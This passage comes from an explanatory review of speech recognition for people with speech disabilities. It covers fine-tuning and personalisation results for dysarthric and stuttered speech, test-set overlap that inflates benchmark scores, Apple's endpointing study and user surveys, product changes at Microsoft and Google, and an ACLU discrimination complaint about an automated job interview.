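To see who benefited, Nguyen and colleagues grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors unadapted Whisper made on their speech. The table shows CER on sentences not in the training data.

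| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Parakeet before fine-tuning | Parakeet after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5–15% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15–30% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Recognition improved most for the speakers who started with the highest error rates, both in percentage points and in the share of errors removed. But about three errors remained for every ten characters, so many of their transcribed sentences would still be hard to use.

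Results vary just as widely between individuals. The Hugging Face model had a WER of 11.51% on the same 124 people, but individual rates ranged from 1.2% to 71.5%. Sixty-five people were below 10%, and 12 were above 30%. The average was 7.5% for speakers with Parkinson's disease, 20.4% for those with cerebral palsy and 21.6% for those with Down syndrome.

### Sentences the model has already seen

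SAP gives many participants the same prompts to read, so a test can include new speakers reading sentences from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this affects error rates. For new speakers, their fine-tuned model had a CER of 2.58% on sentences that appeared in its training data and 6.42% on sentences that did not. For speakers in the training data reading new sentences, the CER was 5.02%.

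Before fine-tuning, Parakeet had a higher error rate on the familiar sentences (16.18%) than on the new ones (9.89%), so the familiar sentences were not easier in themselves. Many of them are short commands, and length explains part of the difference after fine-tuning, but among recordings of similar length, the new sentences still had about 1.7 times as many errors. The model seems to have partly learned which sentences were likely.

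This can make a recogniser perform much better on a benchmark than it would in use. About 78% of the recordings of those 124 speakers contain familiar sentences. On all their recordings, CER for the worst-recognised group fell from 56% to 16%, compared with a fall from 51.9% to 30.6% on new sentences alone. The Hugging Face model's 11.51% WER comes from the same recordings and is probably lower for the same reason. The 2025 challenge avoided this problem by leaving familiar sentences out of its ranking.

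When people repeated sentences they had themselves recorded for training, the character error rate (CER) was only 0.75%. That result is useful to someone who gives the same ten commands to a lamp and a television every day, but it is a poor guide to how well the model would handle a dictated email or a conversation.

A mistake in the training data can also produce misleading test results. The first version of the Hugging Face model was trained on transcripts that included the interview questions shown on the speaker's screen, although nobody read them aloud. The developer tested it on transcripts with the same mistake and measured a WER of 13.46%. On the challenge's hidden test, the model's WER was 32.08%, compared with 17.45% for the recogniser it was meant to improve.

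### Giving Gemini examples of a voice

Google DeepMind has tried to personalise a recogniser without training a new model for each user. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Personalizer*, adapted the audio-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their method works as follows:

1. The team built thousands of training examples from Euphonia and SAP. Each contained ten recordings of one person with transcripts, and another recording of the same person for Gemini to transcribe.
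2. Training corrected Gemini only for its errors on that last recording, which taught it to use the other ten as a guide to the voice.
3. The team mixed in examples with a single recording and no guide, so that the model would also work for people who had supplied nothing.
4. A new user records a few phrases with known text. The system supplies these to Gemini along with whatever the person says next, and the model's parameters stay the same.

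None of the test speakers appeared in the training data. On the Euphonia test, WER was 16.3% with no examples, 11.3% with five from the same speaker and 9.5% with 19. Five examples from other speakers raised it to 18.8%. This is good evidence that Gemini used the recordings to adjust to the person. But recordings of one person may share a microphone and a room, so some of the gain could come from the recording conditions rather than the voice. The written clinical profiles that Moure and colleagues tested made no such difference.

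Recording 19 phrases would take three to five minutes at the pace of Euphonia's participants, compared with four to seven hours for 1,500. On a set of recordings that Google had used before, Gemini with 19 examples had a WER of 13.9%, while the older models trained separately for each person had 11.3%. A few minutes of recording therefore provided much of the benefit of personalisation, though Gemini costs more to run than those small models.

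The method worked less well for people with severe impairments. With 19 examples, WER was 4.2% for mild impairments, 11.2% for moderate ones and 26.7% for severe ones. Euphonia's results on home commands suggest that people with severe impairments might still gain from recording hundreds of phrases, but they are also likely to find it the most exhausting. Better examples might help. With the five examples whose wording was closest to the test sentence, overall WER fell to 9.9%, nearly as low as with 19 random ones. A real system could not choose examples this way, because the choice depends on what the person is about to say.

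Agarwal and colleagues also report a WER of 5.3% for Gemini on one SAP test set, compared with 5.97% for the 2025 challenge winner. Their version of the test set had about 17,000 recordings, more than twice as many as the challenge scored after removing sentences that appeared in the training data. It therefore probably included sentences that had been used to train Gemini. On SAP's other test set, Gemini's WER was 9.5%, worse than the winner's 8.11%.

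### Stuttered speech

Researchers have far fewer recordings of stuttering to train on, and some have made their own. Muhammad, Djuliansah and colleagues (2026), in *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language*, found no collection of stuttered Indonesian. They used fixed rules and a language model to add repetitions, prolongations and fillers to ordinary sentences, then converted the sentences to audio with a speech synthesiser. Indonesian is particularly difficult because it repeats words as part of its grammar. A recogniser has to keep the repetition in "sapi-sapi", the plural of "sapi" (cow), but drop the repetition in "sa-sa-sapi", which is a stutter.

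Fine-tuning a small Whisper model on about 10,000 of these clips cut WER on stuttered speech from 81.8% to 12.6%. The test clips were also synthetic, and the method for generating stutters left out blocks, so the result does not show that the model would work for an Indonesian who stutters. WER on fluent synthetic speech also fell, from 10.0% to 6.4%, which suggests that some of the improvement came from adapting to the synthesiser.

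*Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026), which studies Mandarin, has a stronger design because it bases its synthetic speech on real recordings of stuttering and tests the fine-tuned recognisers on real speech.

Those real recordings exist largely because people who stutter collected them. AImpower.org, SAP's partner for stuttered English, worked with StammerTalk, a community of Chinese speakers who stutter, to collect recordings in Mandarin. *Towards Fair and Inclusive Speech Recognition for Stuttering*, by Li and Wu, describes the collection as the first of its kind. It contains 50 hours of conversation and spoken commands from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*. The researchers have used it to test and fine-tune speech recognisers.

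### One speaker with 92 hours of recordings

One German speaker has recorded almost twice as much speech as those 72 people combined. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports on this speaker, whose dysarthria comes from a viral brain disease. The speaker read 92 hours of text, mainly fairy tales, at home and with long breaks. Before fine-tuning, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 128.4% for this person. Training on just 1.4 hours of recordings reduced it to 15.8%, and training on all of them reduced it to 9.7%.

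The team put a fine-tuned model into a phone app that shows the transcript and can read it aloud. The speaker uses it in daily life and corrects its mistakes, which has produced another 8.8 hours of recordings. Recognizing this everyday speech took much more training data than recognizing the fairy tales. With 1.4 hours of training data, the WER was still 38.0%. It fell to 16.1% with 22.5 hours and to 7.8% with all the read speech.

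A personalised speech recognition model does not always need a large team. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese that a researcher with a speech disorder designed, trained and tested on one home computer, without sending any recordings to an outside server.

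## Surveys, user studies and reports from products in use

Most tests and training experiments give a recogniser a complete recording and compare its output with a transcript. In daily use, the software also has to wait until the speaker has finished, and people have to find it worth the effort of speaking. Surveys and companies' reports on their products can cover both, but surveys include only people who choose to respond, and companies decide which results to publish.

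### Apple's survey of people who stutter

In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter and analysed recordings from 91, of whom 53 also took the survey. The survey dates from mid-2022 and the recordings from 2020 and 2021, so the results describe an older generation of voice assistants.

Of the 59 respondents who had used an assistant, 36 said they would use one more often if it did not cut them off, and 34 said assistants did not understand them well enough. About two-thirds of all respondents said strangers always or usually understood their speech, but more than half of the assistant users said assistants understood them only sometimes or less often.

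Forty-four of the 57 people who had been cut off thought the software had mistaken a pause or a block for the end of their sentence. One respondent said that this "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse", so a cut-off can lead to more stuttering and further cut-offs. Wake words such as "Alexa" worked only sometimes or less often for 25 of the 61 respondents. A failed wake word produces no transcript, so word error rate (WER) doesn't include it.

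Dictation cut users off less often because they usually end it by pressing a button. Their main complaint about dictation was wrong words, and some disliked seeing their repetitions and fillers written out. Better recognition would not remove every obstacle, because 22 of the assistant users did not want other people to hear them talking to a device and 13 said speaking took too much physical effort. Still, 53 of the 61 respondents were at least somewhat interested in an assistant that could understand them accurately.

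Some phones, including the iPhone, let the user hold down a button while speaking, which turns off endpointing. All 27 respondents who had used a device with this feature found it useful, and 14 called it extremely useful. It does not help with a smart speaker across the room, and it may not suit people whose condition also affects their hands.

### How a block becomes the end of a turn

Apple's endpointing model repeatedly estimated the probability that the user had finished speaking, using cues such as the length of the silence and whether the last word was a plausible ending. The system stopped listening once the estimate passed a threshold, which Apple had set so that the system cut off 3% of commands from the general population. For 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off 23.8% of commands, and seven of them had more than half their commands cut off.

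People who blocked more often had more cut-offs (a correlation of 0.64). Blocks were the dysfluency most closely linked to cut-offs but had no significant correlation with word error rate (WER), so measuring only WER would understate the harm they do. Repeated parts of words had the strongest correlation with WER, at 0.85.

Lea and colleagues tested three changes on these 41 people's recordings, after using recordings from the other 50 to choose the settings. The first change was a higher threshold, which makes the system wait longer. They tried three thresholds, each based on people with a different severity of stuttering.

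| Threshold based on | Commands cut off | Median wait after speech ends |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The smallest increase prevented about four-fifths of the cut-offs but added 1.2 seconds to the typical wait. Someone who rarely blocks might find the longer wait annoying, so the researchers suggest letting users choose between a few settings.

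The second change dealt with inserted words, which made up 81% of the recogniser's errors. The team gave more weight to likely word sequences and penalised extra words more heavily, which cut the average WER from 25.4% to 12.4%. The third change deleted fillers and unlikely repetitions from the finished text. Together, the second and third changes brought WER down to 9.9%. They can also introduce errors, such as deleting the second "so" from "I am so so happy" or replacing a rare word with a common one.

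Even before these changes, the system chose the wrong action for only 10.4% of commands, because an assistant can often work out a request from a faulty transcript. The changes cut that rate to 5.4%. For voice commands, WER therefore overstated one problem and missed another. All these tests used stored recordings that people had made alone in quiet places. Nobody used the modified system, so the study cannot show whether people would have accepted the longer wait or stuttered less when they no longer felt rushed.

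### Pauses in newer voice assistants

Some systems still detect the end of a turn by a fixed length of silence, while others use a trained neural network. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model with Primary Speaker Segmentation for Real-Time Conversational AI* (2026) also describes Smart Turn, an open-source model that predicts from the audio whether a person has finished a turn. Such a model could in principle keep waiting after "Set a timer for", however long the silence lasts. But if it was trained mainly on fluent speech, it might still misjudge a block or a gasp.

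Long pauses remain a problem for conversational models, which answer in speech. In tests reported in *People Making Conversation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Realtime started talking during 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds. Its reply takes about a second to arrive, by which time a short pause has ended. This delay seems to prevent many interruptions, so a faster version could interrupt more often unless it also became better at recognizing when a speaker hasn't finished. Models that can listen and speak at the same time started talking during 20% to 28% of the shortest pauses, though their rates rose less as pauses got longer.

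These figures group pauses by length, not by whether the speaker stutters, so they do not give an interruption rate for stuttering blocks. But a silent block of three seconds would fall in the range where GPT Realtime interrupted most often.

### What people who stutter and clinicians want

People who stutter still made the same complaint in a more recent survey. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, questioned 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, and reviewed 228 research papers. The paper calls assistants that stop listening during blocks, repetitions or long pauses "Impatient ASR".

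About 42% of the adults who stutter used no voice-based AI tools. Some may prefer typing, but the researchers report that frustration and anxiety lead many to avoid these tools. People who have given up do not appear in a company's usage data, so the average error rate could fall as those with the worst results leave.

The survey reached people through clinicians' professional networks and local communities, so it may overrepresent people who have had speech therapy. Most respondents who stutter were under 45 and rated their stuttering as mild to moderate. The 42% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for everyone who stutters.

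People who stutter generally preferred intended transcripts, while the clinicians preferred verbatim ones. About 59% of the speech recognition papers focused on intended transcripts and the rest on verbatim ones, though few stated their aim clearly.

Even an accurate intended transcript can miss what a speaker wanted to convey. *Cripping AI* (2026), which draws on AImpower.org's work, quotes Christopher Constantino, a speech-language pathologist who stutters, as saying that pauses and silences can be "meaningful and purposeful". Some people also avoid a block by replacing the word they were about to say, so a recogniser could have a WER of 0% on a sentence that differs from the one the speaker first wanted to say.

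The gap between research and users' needs is wider in other areas. Of the 228 papers, 170 try to identify stuttering, mostly by sorting short clips into types. Both groups would rather have a tool that marks when and where stuttering occurs, so they can track how it changes between situations. Although 72 papers have "detection" in their titles, only six locate stuttering in time. None of the review's seven research categories is devoted to endpointing, despite the complaints about it.

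Researchers increasingly train speech recognition models on synthetic stuttering, although many of the people surveyed were willing to donate real recordings. Synthetic speech may miss how much a person's stuttering varies. Most respondents said their stuttering became much worse in formal or high-pressure situations, such as interviews. A test on relaxed speech may therefore underestimate the errors they would face in those situations.

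### Product changes at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft trained its Azure speech service, which other companies build into their products, on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. The project, which Microsoft helps to fund, reports that the service's accuracy improved by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. These are relative gains, and the project doesn't give error rates from before or after the change. If the figures refer to the share of errors removed, a 60% gain could mean that the word error rate fell from 50% to 20%, or from 10% to 4%. At 20%, many sentences would still be hard to use.

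Microsoft compared the new model with the one already in use and checked that accuracy on typical speech did not fall. Microsoft ran this test itself, and the independent test by Mei and colleagues predates the update, so it cannot confirm the improvement.

Google turned its Euphonia research into an Android app called Project Relate. Users record 500 phrases and get a personalised model within about a day. The app can transcribe their speech, repeat it in a clearer synthetic voice or let them dictate into other apps. Google Research estimates that 300 phrases take 30 to 90 minutes to record, so 500 would take roughly one to two and a half hours.

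Google's *Help center* stated in July 2026 that the app was not accepting new users, but existing users could continue using it. It also warned that the app becomes less useful if a person's voice is changing quickly, as can happen with ALS, and may not work well for people whose close friends and family cannot understand them. The app rates each personalised model as low, medium or high, so these ratings cannot be compared with the error rates of other products.

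One of Relate's original purposes is also much less relevant now. In *A communication tool for people with non-standard speech*, Google presented the app partly as a way to use Google Assistant. The company began replacing Assistant with Gemini on Android phones on 4 September 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026*.

### A deaf applicant's automated job interview

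Recognition errors can have worse consequences than a failed command if an employer uses speech software to assess people. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The complaint concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally for the software company Intuit since 2019, receiving annual bonuses, and applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024.

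The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that Intuit required D.K. to do a video interview on a platform made by HireVue. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit told her the platform had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and had to rely on Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

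The complaint also alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed D.K.'s answers badly and gave her a lower score as a result. The ACLU cites a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues, in which recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The study is evidence of a general risk, but it cannot show what happened in her interview.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, the claim that poor transcription lowered her score would fail, but the claim about missing captions would remain.

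The complaint also alleges that software misheard D.K. in her earlier job at Intuit, where it checked whether employees followed a script on customer calls, and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. She raised the problem with her supervisors, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. The low score may have counted against her when she applied for promotion, according to the complaint.

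The case appears to have produced no public ruling or settlement. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, listed no outcome on its page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* in November 2025. In October 2026, the ACLU filed a complaint in California against another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but the ACLU also raises the concern that AI video interviews may work less well for disabled applicants.
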